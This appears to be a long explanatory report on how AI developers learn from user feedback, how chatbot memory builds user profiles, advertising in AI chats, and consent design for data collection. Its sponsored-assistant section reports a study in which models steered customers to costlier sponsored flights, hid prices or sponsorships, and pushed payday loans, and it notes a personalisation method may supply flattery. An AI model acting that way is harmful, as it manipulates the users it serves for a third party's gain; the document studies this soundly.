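Some user complaints are wrong or irrelevant. To deal with this, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) proposed a method called UNO in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*. UNO first turns a complaint into short rules. If a user objects that a news story about a scientific paper is too technical, the rules might be to use plain language and emphasise the practical effects. UNO then has the model predict the rules from the request alone and measures how much the predicted rules differ from what the user said.

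A small difference suggests that the lesson is close to what the model already knows, so UNO trains the model on it directly. A large difference could mean that the user has taught the model something new, or that the user was mistaken or wanted something odd. Wang and colleagues argue that the system cannot tell which, and call this the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma". When the difference is large, UNO leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate critic to comment on the model's drafts.

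On tasks with short requests and long answers, UNO raised the score of the model Qwen3-8B from 74.4 to 77.1, while ordinary training on the same processed data lowered it to about 70. But UNO takes 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to answer on average. It also manages, but doesn't resolve, the dilemma that the complaints most useful for training are the ones a developer has least reason to trust. Asking the user a short question, such as whether they always want plain language, would settle many of these complaints.

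A user's complaint can be sensible but apply only once. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into parts and had a model sort the parts into three kinds. A "Fix" is something every good answer to the request would need, such as a correct fact. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as explaining the idea with a kitchen analogy. A "Null" offers nothing to learn about the original request, such as an unrelated demand for a poem. In one analysis of real chats, 19% of the parts were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Nulls.

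Their method, SLIFT, uses Fixes to change the model's default behaviour. A second component learns from Specs, and decides from the request and the draft answer whether a refinement is needed. Training the default behaviour on both Fixes and Specs lowered one model's average score from 53.2 to 51.1. One request for an analogy is weak evidence that the person generally wants analogies, and even weaker evidence that other people do. When Li and colleagues trained the second component without examples of answers it should leave alone, it made so many unnecessary changes that accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

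With simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. With real chats, it improved another model by about 4 points on following instructions, but only 1 point on new requests from the same kind of users. Li and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that real users give less usable feedback. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant and specific, identified a problem and gave the model something to act on. Feedback met this standard in 97% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% of tasks with real ones. UNO's main results also come from simulated users, so its gains may be smaller with real users too.

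### Signals that people don't put into words

The methods so far change a model for everyone. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, tried to adapt one to each user without retraining it or writing down what the person likes. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. UPSHIFT records these numbers for the first answer in a conversation and for the answer after the user's feedback, and takes the difference. It averages the differences over a user's S conversations:

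v = (1/S) Σ (h_after − h_first)

When the same user asks something new, UPSHIFT adds a small multiple of v to the model's internal numbers. If someone keeps asking for missing steps in mathematical explanations, the differences between topics should mostly cancel out, leaving a tendency to show more steps.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles, each of whom had 60 conversations with the model. Another model, acting as the same user, then judged answers on new topics. UPSHIFT's best version raised Qwen3-8B's rating from 1364 to 1605 on the Elo scale used in chess. With a gap of this size, the higher-rated model would normally win about four comparisons in five.

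Much of the gain may not have been personal, because a large part of what UPSHIFT learned was probably what most people ask for. In a check on five users, answers adjusted with the user's own v scored only about 32 to 72 points higher than answers adjusted with another user's. A language model also inferred the simulated users' preferences from job histories, so real people's tastes may vary more. A single v can't represent someone who wants detailed answers about mathematics and short ones about travel. Wang and colleagues warn that some users prefer flattery or unjustified confidence, which the method would supply.

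Mouse movements require even less of the user. In their webcam and mouse experiment, Chang and colleagues predicted which of two answers a person preferred from signs such as how long they spent on each and how far down they read. They then used the predictions to train eight small models, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the models' answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from mouse data raised the average rating by 0.35 points. Predictions from mouse and gaze data together raised it by 0.19, even though they were slightly more accurate than those from mouse data alone. Training on the participants' stated choices raised it by 0.11.

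Observing people seems to have worked better here than asking them, but as with GroupLens's reading times, the prediction model needed the participants' stated choices to learn what their movements meant. Chang and colleagues think the predictions had an advantage because each came with a level of confidence, so training could give more weight to the clear cases. The stated choices had no such measure, though a company could ask people how sure they were.

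The participants also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer before asking another question. Someone glancing at a chatbot during a meeting would produce much less informative data. When people judged a small sample of the trained models' answers, they agreed only weakly with one another. Chang and colleagues warn that their work might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

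### Why code is easier to learn from than conversation

Evidence about a piece of code keeps arriving after the programmer's first reaction to it. The code has to run, and it may have to pass automatic tests and a colleague's review. Cursor measures a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. If Composer writes something that looks right but fails the next day, and the programmer removes it, the Keep Rate falls even if the programmer never complains.

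Checking later whether code has survived still measures behaviour and can mislead. Code may survive because nobody has looked at it again, or disappear because the project changed direction. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which the people in charge of software projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. It points out that a high acceptance rate does not show whether small quality problems build up over months.

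Waiting longer also makes it harder to tell what to reward. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours at a time, so users will give feedback less often, but it will be clearer because they will be judging a finished result. But a single judgment on hours of work doesn't identify which of thousands of steps went wrong. Cursor describes this as a growing difficulty in its account of a later model, Composer 2.5, and adds written feedback on particular points in the task.

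Most conversations have no equivalent of the Keep Rate. Users often read an answer and leave, which could mean that it was perfect or that it was useless. They can complain only about faults they notice during the conversation. A user may thank the model for a confident but false answer about a medicine, then discover the error weeks later or never.

Some chatbot tasks leave a trace that a company could check. If an assistant drafts an email, the company may be able to see how much the user changes before sending it. If it books the traveller's room in Lisbon, it can see whether the traveller cancels. But if the traveller puts up with a noisy room, the booking looks like a success, and the simplest way to find out about the noise is to ask after the trip.

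## How chatbots build profiles of their users

If the traveller says afterwards that the room in Lisbon was noisy, the assistant has to keep that answer to use it on the next trip. Developers do this with *memory*, a feature that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. The developer's software keeps notes about the user outside the model and adds relevant ones to the text the model reads before it answers, without changing the model's weights after each chat. Memory therefore affects only one person's answers, unlike Cursor's training on live use. The notes are usually in plain words, so the user can read and correct them.

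### From a remark to a memory

Suppose the traveller writes, "We want one more trip before my daughter starts school." The software might store the note "User has a young daughter". When the traveller asks for a hotel in Porto months later, the software finds the note and gives it to the model with the request. The model then suggests family rooms without having to ask about children.

ChatGPT used to keep a list of short, separate entries about the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a newer version that continually updates a broader summary, though some users can switch back to the list. ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing guidance the user writes. Since April 2025, it has also been able to use old chats, including details it never saved as a memory, according to *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations*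 (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum.

Claude sorts its notes by topic. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude now saves them during a chat, while the older version summarised conversations every 24 hours. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date. Gemini stores "chat summaries" and "personalised insights", according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) describes a feature that saves details from one-to-one chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp and Messenger.

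The software also has to choose which notes to use. Google says Gemini works out from the request whether past chats or connected apps could help, and ChatGPT likewise doesn't search a user's history for every response. When ChatGPT uses memory, it can add remembered details to a web search. Someone who once mentioned being vegetarian may then get only vegetarian restaurants when they ask for dinner near their hotel, and never learn which places the search left out. ChatGPT can list the sources of personal information below an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

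### What users can see and delete

All four companies let users inspect at least part of the assistant's memory. Removing a fact can take several steps because it may be stored in more than one place.

| Assistant | What users can inspect | How to remove a remembered fact |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that may omit details, or a list of saved memories | Delete the memory, the chat it came from and any copies in files or connected apps |
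| Claude | Every topic in memory | Edit or delete the topic, since deleting the chat leaves it in place |
| Gemini | A summary and past chats | Delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect any app that contains it |
| Meta AI | A list of saved details | Delete it in settings or tell the assistant to forget it |

Meta gives "Forget that I'm a vegan" as an example of what users can tell its chatbot. In ChatGPT, choosing "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant less likely to bring a fact up but doesn't delete its source. Turning ChatGPT's memory off doesn't delete old chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. If a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

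Anthropic turns memory on by default for personal accounts. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced the same default for Gemini users in the UK in April 2026. But Google's privacy notice lists consent as its legal ground for Memory in the UK and the EU.

Anthropic asks users for permission to store information on sensitive subjects, such as health, religion and politics. Claude saves this information only if the user turns on a separate setting, and it shows a notice each time it does. It never stores some facts, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks. OpenAI warns only, in its current documentation, that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

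### What ChatGPT had stored about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what an earlier version of ChatGPT's memory contained. Users can't normally show researchers the full record of how a memory arose, but European data protection law (the GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers analysed ChatGPT data that 80 people, recruited through the research platform Prolific, had requested and donated. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations.

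At the time, ChatGPT saved a memory by calling a tool named "bio", and each call left a trace in the downloaded files. Dash and colleagues matched these traces to the messages that had triggered them and found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 people. In conversations that produced any memories, about one message in eleven led to one.

Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". The researchers conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The true share could be somewhat lower, because the phrases they list are English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. An unrequested memory can also record what a user stated rather than what ChatGPT guessed. For example, someone who writes "I'm a nurse" has disclosed their job, even if they never asked ChatGPT to save it.

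Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the contents of the memories. It labeled 28% of them as containing personal data, such as names and details of people's economic or social identity, and 7% as containing data in the categories that the GDPR protects most strictly, mostly about health. These figures are rough, since GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 memories. The 28% is probably too low by the GDPR's definition of personal data, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person.

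OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked it to. If GPT-4o's labels are right, about 140 memories contained such information. Even if all 84 requests had been about sensitive matters, users would not have asked ChatGPT to store around 60 of these memories.

GPT-4o also found psychological information, which covers any mention of what a person feels, believes, intends or wants, in 52% of the memories. In one, ChatGPT had recorded that the user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, but most were less intimate. Of the memories with psychological information, 73% (about 38% of the whole collection) mentioned desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, and 14% mentioned emotions.

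The study counted separate saved entries in a system that many users no longer have. The newer version instead rewrites a summary and draws on more sources. This probably gives explicit requests an even smaller role, but nobody can calculate the new share from the old one.

### Recording a fact and inferring a taste

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. That figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's earlier messages or memories. The overlap fell to 47% when the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it. Word overlap is a weak test of accuracy, since "User is allergic to nuts" and "User is not allergic to nuts" share nearly all their words.

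A second test is better suited to distinguishing what users disclosed from what the chatbot inferred. In this test, GPT-4o rated how well the user's history supported each memory.

| Relation to what the user had said | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Stated directly, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Not supported | 4% |

Most of the profile consisted of things people had told ChatGPT, but roughly a fifth went beyond what they had said. Some of the unsupported memories may have been accurate, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

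One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been making a playlist for somebody else. Google gives a similar example for Gemini, which might infer from hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course that they love golf, when they are actually there because their son plays.

Even an accurate record can go out of date, for example when a traveller's budget changes. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT favoured lasting goals over passing moods, which makes its records less likely to go out of date, although goals change too.

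### What remembering saves

People have good reasons to want an assistant with memory. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a user who only has to explain once how their team defines its metrics. Someone with a gluten allergy can ask for a week of recipes without mentioning the allergy each time. Anthropic gives no figures for how much repetition this prevents, but even small reductions would add up for anyone who uses an assistant every day. Google said it connected Gemini to its other apps in response to a top user request.

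Memory can also make a question worth asking. In the Lisbon example, a question worth 0.4 was not worth asking, because answering it was a burden of 0.5. If the assistant can remember the answer, and the traveller's preferences stay the same, the answer is worth 0.4 on every trip. By the second trip its total value is 0.8, which exceeds the burden of answering once.

If assistants ask so little mainly because answering is a burden, memory should lead them to ask more, at least with new users, because they can reuse the answers. Custom instructions serve a similar purpose, but users have to fill them in unprompted. The rest of the profile comes mostly from what people happen to mention. Measuring how many memories began as answers to ChatGPT's questions would be a useful test of this explanation, but Dash and colleagues didn't do so.

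Remembering an answer is better than asking again only while the answer is likely to still be true. A wrong booking loses the traveller 8 units, and answering a new question loses them about 0.5. If the chance that their preference has changed is q, relying on memory has an expected loss of 8q, so it is better than asking when q is below about 6%. If the traveller always notices the mistake and can rebook for a loss of 1, q can be as high as 50%. An assistant can therefore safely remember a preference for window seats, but it should check an old budget before paying for a non-refundable room.

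Some requests need no personal detail. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites messages before the user sends them. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. They tried it on 36 messages that had led ChatGPT to save a memory, and judged the answers to be just as useful in about nine cases out of ten. This wouldn't work for the person with the gluten allergy, because the right recipe depends on the detail the tool would remove.

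### Why a profile makes it harder to leave

A user who has spent a year explaining their work and family to one assistant has to start again with another. Android Authority reported in March 2026 that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep its memory and their chat history, though it gave no data. Sanglaji (2026) wrote in *Make the switch*, Google's announcement of new import tools for Gemini, that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". Google had a reason to say this, since it wanted to attract users from rivals.

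Gemini lets users import memories from another assistant in two ways. They can paste a prompt from Gemini into their old assistant, which writes a summary of what it remembers, and then paste that summary into Gemini. They can also upload a file of their old chats. Anthropic lets people move memories into and out of Claude. These tools make switching easier, but the old assistant may leave things out of its summary, and users can't take with them a connection that only one company offers.

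Memory makes retention harder to interpret. Some people stay with an assistant because it gives better answers, and others because they don't want to explain themselves again to a new one. Both groups look the same in a company's retention figures, so an A/B test of memory might show more users coming back even if their satisfaction hadn't changed.

### Advertising based on AI chats

Dash and colleagues contrast ChatGPT's memory with the profiles kept by advertising platforms. An advertiser can often manage with a broad category such as "interested in travel", while an assistant needs details, such as that a user wants to take their daughter to Porto before September. Those details are also worth more to a hotel that wants to advertise, so memory gives a company a more valuable advertising profile even if the company built the feature only to improve answers.

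Companies currently differ in how much they use this information for ads. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI doesn't use memories or past chats to choose ads in ChatGPT. Google says it doesn't use Gemini app chats to show ads and promises to tell users clearly if this changes. That promise doesn't cover Search, where Google may use information from a connected Gmail account for advertising.

In October 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the content and ads they see on its platforms. Its example was a chat about hiking, which could lead to recommendations for hiking groups or ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target ads.

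### When the assistant has a sponsor

Ads shown beside an answer don't change the answer. But a company could also have its assistant recommend whatever earns the company a commission. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave when their instructions encourage such recommendations.

Wu and colleagues set up a flight-booking assistant and told it that the company earned a commission from certain airlines and would like it to favour them. They worded this as a suggestion, which left the model some room to put the customer first. In the first experiment, a customer asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a much more expensive sponsored one. They tested 23 models, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's bias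 for or against a particular airline wouldn't affect the result.

All but five of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

The models also treated customers differently according to how wealthy they seemed. The requests in this part of the study never stated an income but included details such as the customer's occupation. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of the customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. *Et Tu, Brute?* found a similar pattern in agents that had no sponsor.

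In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues gave the models exact figures for wealth and commission, and described their choices with the formula

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γrc_s

Here, c_s is the price of the sponsored flight, c_n the price of the other one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. α is the model's basic tendency to favour the sponsor, β its sensitivity to the customer's interests and γ its sensitivity to the company's. If the sponsored flight costs $300 more, the middle fraction is −0.3 for a customer with $1,000 but only −0.003 for one with $100,000, so a model with a positive β gives the extra $300 much less weight when the customer is richer. Most models responded to this term. They responded less consistently to the size of the commission, but their basic tendency to favour the sponsor was usually high.

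In the second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the condition, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. But across all models, 21% of the responses that mentioned the sponsored flight concealed the price, and 65% didn't disclose the sponsorship, so the customer would have had little reason to suspect that the suggestion served a sponsor.

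In a third experiment, the customer was in serious financial trouble and the sponsor offered payday loans, short-term loans with very high charges. Every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the loans at least 60% of the time. Claude almost never did, so a model can follow a commercial instruction in some cases and ignore it when the harm is obvious.

Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest made many of them recommend the sponsored flight less often, but few stopped completely. Even with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it in more than 90% of trials. A company therefore can't assume that one sentence in an assistant's instructions will be enough to make it serve users.

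The study doesn't measure what happens in ChatGPT. When OpenAI announced its ads in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. Wu and colleagues used only written instructions to make models favour sponsors, but a company could also train a model to do so. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The flights in the study differed mainly in price, whereas a real traveller might pay more for a better departure time.

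Wu and colleagues didn't test assistants with memory either, and they list this among the topics for future research. In their experiments, the models had to judge a customer's wealth from a single request. An assistant with memory could already have that information. Dash and colleagues found details of economic identity in the ChatGPT memories of 62% of the people they studied.

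## What people do when asked for permission

A company may have to ask permission before it uses someone's chats or bookings. Finding out what the request covers takes much longer than the one tap needed to agree. Researchers have mostly studied these requests on websites that ask visitors to accept cookies, the small files that let a site or an advertiser recognise the same browser later.

### Ten minutes to read and seven seconds to answer

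In 2008, McDonald and Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visit, once a year. For one person, the time is

T = R × n

where R is the time to read one policy and n is the number of different sites the person visits in a year. The median policy among 75 popular sites was 2,514 words long, which takes about ten minutes at 250 words a minute. To estimate n, they started with the sites an average user visited in March 2008, about 59 at work and 112 at home. They multiplied these by 12, then took off 34% and 26% for repeat visits. That left 1,462 sites a year, whose policies would take 244 hours to read, or 40 minutes a day.

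Skimming would still take 154 hours, because people in an online test needed about 6.3 minutes to find one basic fact in a policy. The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours for full reading, which doesn't match its table. Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, uses 244 hours and quotes Cranor, who studies privacy policies, saying that even she doesn't spend that long on them.

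McDonald and Cranor valued an hour of leisure at a quarter of the average wage and an hour at work at twice the wage. At those rates, the time spent reading would be worth $3,534 a year per person and $781 billion for the whole country, compared with about $21 billion for all online advertising in 2007. Nearly four-fifths of the total comes from reading at work, so it depends heavily on valuing that time at twice the wage. The number of sites is also uncertain, because the allowance for repeat visits comes from comparing weeks with months, and people may return to the same sites more often over a whole year. But even a quarter of the estimated reading time would be 61 hours a year per person.

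People avoid nearly all of the burden of permission requests by not reading them. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment in which American internet users spent an average of 7.34 seconds on a cookie banner. If every site had one, the time would be worth about $4 a week per person at the average wage. People's answers therefore depend on what they can take in within a few seconds.

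### How the design changes the answer

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. One version had a tick box for each category of cookie, such as analytics or marketing, and the boxes were already ticked for some visitors and empty for others. Among those who accepted or declined everything, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were ticked and 0.16% when they were empty. Cookiebot, a company that supplies cookie notices to websites, gave the researchers about 3 million records from 2,000 sites, where the figures were 98.84% and 5.59%.

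Most people submitted the boxes as they found them, typically within seven or eight seconds, so neither 84% nor 0.16% is a good estimate of how many visitors wanted the cookies. When the notice had plain "Accept" and "Decline" buttons instead, more visitors accepted than declined.

The site's owner can also influence how many people answer at all. In another of the experiments, 37.1% of visitors responded to a notice in the bottom left corner, where it covered what they were trying to read, but only 2.9% responded to a thin bar at the top. Adding a link to the privacy policy did not significantly change how many responded.

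A company can get a similar effect without pre-ticking any boxes, by making refusal slower. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five most common consent tools. Only 12.6% let visitors reject everything in as few clicks as it took to accept. Sites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315. On sites that described these companies, the descriptions totalled 7,985 words on average, which takes about half an hour to read.

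Nouwens and colleagues then gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent requests into their ordinary browsing. Each person answered 32 requests in eight designs. Moving "reject all" off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although people could still reach it with another click. Showing the purposes or the companies on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. People chose particular purposes or companies in only 17 of the 1,280 answers, so even the detailed requests mostly got all-or-nothing answers.

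Nouwens and colleagues' participants were mostly young and university-educated, and the researchers recruited many of them through a computer science mailing list. The researchers think ordinary users would understand requests for permission less well.

### When both answers take one click

Farronato and colleagues ran a larger test with 563 American users of the Chrome browser. Their extension showed a cookie banner on 20 assigned websites, then on many of the sites that participants visited over the following week. It chose one of six designs at random for each site and passed the answer on to the website where it could. These are the approximate results from the week of ordinary browsing:

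| First page of the banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows both options | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| Hides "reject all" behind "settings" | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| Hides "accept all" behind "settings" | 18% | 23% | 52% |

Hiding an option greatly changed how many people chose it. Colours and button order mattered much less. Putting "accept all" at the top raised acceptance by 3.8 points, and also greying out the other buttons didn't raise it further.

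When a consent banner hides the option people want, many give up and close it. Slightly over half of the participants in Farronato and colleagues' study believed that closing the banner meant refusing, but most American sites treat it as acceptance. When the researchers recounted the closed banners by what each person thought closing did, about 62% of the answers were meant as acceptance and 30% as refusal.

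Most people therefore agreed to cookies when agreeing and refusing were equally easy, compared with 0.16% on the German site, where agreeing meant ticking several boxes. The study's rate may be somewhat higher than the general public's, since everyone in the study had been willing to install software that recorded their browsing.

The few who chose individual categories made a sharp distinction between uses, which a single "accept all" button can't record. Of their answers, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and functions, and 7% allowed them for choosing and measuring ads. They are too few to represent everyone, but their answers fit Sood's objection to using Gmail reservations for ads.

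### Asking less often

If each request takes time and yields a poor answer, one remedy is to ask once for all sites. Farronato and colleagues estimated from their data that banning manipulative designs while keeping acceptance as the default would be worth $0.60 per person a week compared with current American practice. Clarifying what closing a banner means would add $0.20. Replacing the banners with a single browser setting would add another $3.70, nearly all from saved time. In a survey, 62.4% of participants said they would prefer such a setting.

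In a newer version of the paper, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) estimate that browser-level controls would bring two and a half times the benefit of banning manipulative designs. The 2025 figures imply a ratio of more than seven. Browser-level controls rank higher in both versions, but the size of their advantage seems to depend a good deal on the model.

The calculation also leaves out how one person's decision affects others. As Ana and Ben's case showed, a company can learn about someone who refuses from people who agree. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) give these links between people's data as a reason to explore collective decisions about consent, and propose "collective consent assemblies". A browser setting would save the time people now spend on banners, but each person would still decide alone.

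### When refusing becomes easy

Apple requires iPhone apps to ask before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt lists the option to refuse first, and Farronato and colleagues note that its wording discourages sharing. They cite an industry report that about 44% of people consented as of 2024, compared with the 61% who accepted cookies in their own experiment. They suspect that people also consider some phone data, such as location, more sensitive than browsing data.

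Apple's wording favours refusal, just as a pre-ticked box favours acceptance, so the comparison doesn't show that 44% is the true level of willingness and 61% is inflated. But Apple loses less from a refusal than a website that designs its own banner, because Apple's prompt covers data that other companies want.

The GDPR, a European law that took effect in May 2018, made refusing easier on many websites. In *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) studied the result with data from a company that places ads on travel booking sites around the world. The company predicts whether each visitor will buy from the site they are on, and shows ads for rival travel agencies to those it predicts won't. The researchers compared changes in major European countries with changes in countries where the law didn't apply.

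The number of cookies the company saw fell by about 12.5%. But the remaining visitors became about 8% more trackable, meaning the company saw a larger share of them again over a given period. Aridor and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who seldom use a site may trust it less and refuse more often, which leaves the regular visitors. And some of those who refused had probably already been protecting themselves by deleting or blocking cookies.

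To see how this second group affects the data, suppose ten people each visit a booking site five times. Eight keep their cookies, and two delete them after every visit. The site counts 18 visitors, because it counts each of the two as five people, and only 8 of the 18 ever return. If those two can refuse cookies instead, they don't appear in the records, and the site counts 8 visitors, all of whom return. The number of cookies falls by more than half although only a fifth of the people refused, so the 12.5% in the study may also overstate how many people opted out.

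The cleaner data made up for some of the loss. Clicks on ads and revenue fell immediately, but advertisers then bid more for the visitors who remained, perhaps because they could tell more reliably which ads led to a purchase. The overall fall in revenue was not statistically significant, and the company's predictions did not become significantly worse. A company may therefore lose less from refusals than would be expected from the number of missing users.

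One person's refusal can also make other people easier to track, because those who refused stopped filling the data with false visitors.

### Who is left in the data

Even if a company can track the remaining visitors better, they may not be typical of everyone. If it learns what people want only from those who agree to share data, its conclusions will fit those people best. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2023) examines how the design of a request affects this problem.

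The researchers asked 5,028 American Facebook users how much money they would want to share five kinds of data with researchers and advertisers. Participants went down a list of prices, saying yes or no to each, and then typed an exact figure. A lottery chose some people for a real sale at a random price, so participants did best by naming the lowest price they would accept. The researchers randomly varied whether "yes", "no" or neither was already selected, and whether the list ran from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100.

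With the list of lower prices, people asked for about $16 less on average, counting every answer above $100 as $100. Preselecting "yes" instead of "no" lowered the asking price by about $5. But the list of lower prices also seems to have annoyed some people, because the share of answers in which people refused to sell at any price rose from 15.5% to 21.2%.

Participants who were younger, poorer or less educated tended to ask for less and were easier to influence. A design that gets the most people to share can therefore make the data less representative, because it mostly adds more of the kinds of people who were already sharing.

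Pressing users harder for permission can make the data either more or less biased, depending on how many have already agreed. If a company asks 100 poorer and 100 richer users, and 60 of the poorer and 40 of the richer agree to a plain request, poorer users make up 60% of the data. If a pushier request persuades 90 and 50, the company gains 40 people, but the poorer share rises to 64%. If the company could persuade 98 and 90, the share would fall to 52%, because few poorer users would be left to add.

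Lin and Strulov-Shlain measured bias as the difference between the people who shared their data and all participants in characteristics such as age and income. Switching from the design that collected the most data to the one with the least bias reduced the bias by about 46% on average, but reduced the number of people sharing by only 8%. Companies that try only to maximise consent may therefore be collecting slightly more data when they could have much less biased data.

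Weighting, which TikTok uses for its surveys, can correct some of this. But TikTok knows how people who ignore a survey behave in the app, while a company may not know enough about people who refuse tracking altogether to work out whom they resemble. Asking a random sample of users directly would help, if those who refuse tracking are still willing to answer.

One of the five kinds of data was the participants' earlier survey answers about themselves and their internet use. On average, they wanted $48.64 for these answers and $67.14 for their Facebook data. Only 7% refused to sell the survey answers at any price, compared with 31.7% for their lists of friends and followers. This suggests that people object less to a company having their answers than to it having records of what they do and whom they know. However, the survey was short and not very personal, so the comparison doesn't cover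 every kind of question.

### Indifference, resignation or poor design

People often say they care a great deal about privacy, then give up personal information for very little. Economists call this the privacy paradox. Aridor and colleagues cite several studies of it, including a 2017 study by Athey, Catalini and Tucker on the effect of small incentives. If people don't mind giving up this information, a company that infers their wishes from behaviour does them little harm. But they may agree because they think refusing is useless, or because the request pushes them into it.

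In Farronato and colleagues' experiment, the acceptance rate for cookies was 61%, even though participants could refuse with one click and the researchers had told them that the extension would try to pass on their choices. This supports the explanation that people accept cookies because they are indifferent to them, since it is hard to attribute the result to refusal being difficult or seeming pointless.

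Indifference explains the price experiment less well. Participants put a higher price on their friends lists than on their posts, and a higher price on a long history of activity than on a short one. The differences between kinds of data held even when Lin and Strulov-Shlain looked only at the first price each person gave. People seem to know which data they care about most but not how many dollars it is worth to them, so the price list can greatly change the amount they name. A person who takes a small reward may not know what a fair price would be.

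There is some evidence of resignation from the German shopping site. Of 94 visitors who described what they thought would happen if they clicked "Decline", 28 expected to lose access to the site and 12 expected it to carry on as if they had accepted. Fewer than 1 in 200 eligible visitors completed the survey, so these respondents may be unusually interested or annoyed. But their suspicion has some basis. Nouwens and colleagues cite research by Matte, Bielova and Santos in which 12.3% of 1,426 sites registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything. Aziz describes in *Why Consent Fails in Practice* how technical faults can also lose people's choices before they reach advertising systems.

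Nouwens and colleagues came closest to measuring what people would endorse. After the experiment, they showed participants a chart of their answers and asked whether these matched their ideal settings. Those who had always accepted or always rejected were satisfied, but 25 of the 40 reported some mismatch. Some wanted more privacy than they had chosen, some had feared that the site would stop working, and some didn't know what their ideal was. They most often blamed the design of the requests, including how frequently they appeared.

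All three explanations seem to hold for some people. Many would accept cookies under any fair design, while a sizeable minority would refuse if it were easy but often fail to when it isn't. A log of clicks on "accept all" mixes the two groups. The word "accept" on the button does not make these clicks better evidence of what people want than any other behavioural signal.

### How AI developers ask

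AI developers face the same choice between asking first and relying on a default when they want to train on users' material. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, from August 2026, reports that some services train on this material only if users give permission, while others do so unless users opt out. Some also offer temporary chats that they don't use for training or memory.

Google asks users before connecting their apps to Personal Intelligence, on a card that shows the options to agree and refuse together. By the standards of the cookie experiments, that is a fairly clear request. But in July 2026, according to Axios, Google said it would train its AI systems on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out. Google may treat the two cases differently because it needs the user's cooperation to link an inbox to another product, whereas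 it receives the Search uploads anyway.

An opt-out default raises the number of people who share, and it also means the company doesn't have to explain what it wants first. Visitors to the German site at least saw the ticked boxes. Someone who uploads a photo to identify a plant may have no reason to look for a training setting, in which case leaving it on is weak evidence that they agree.

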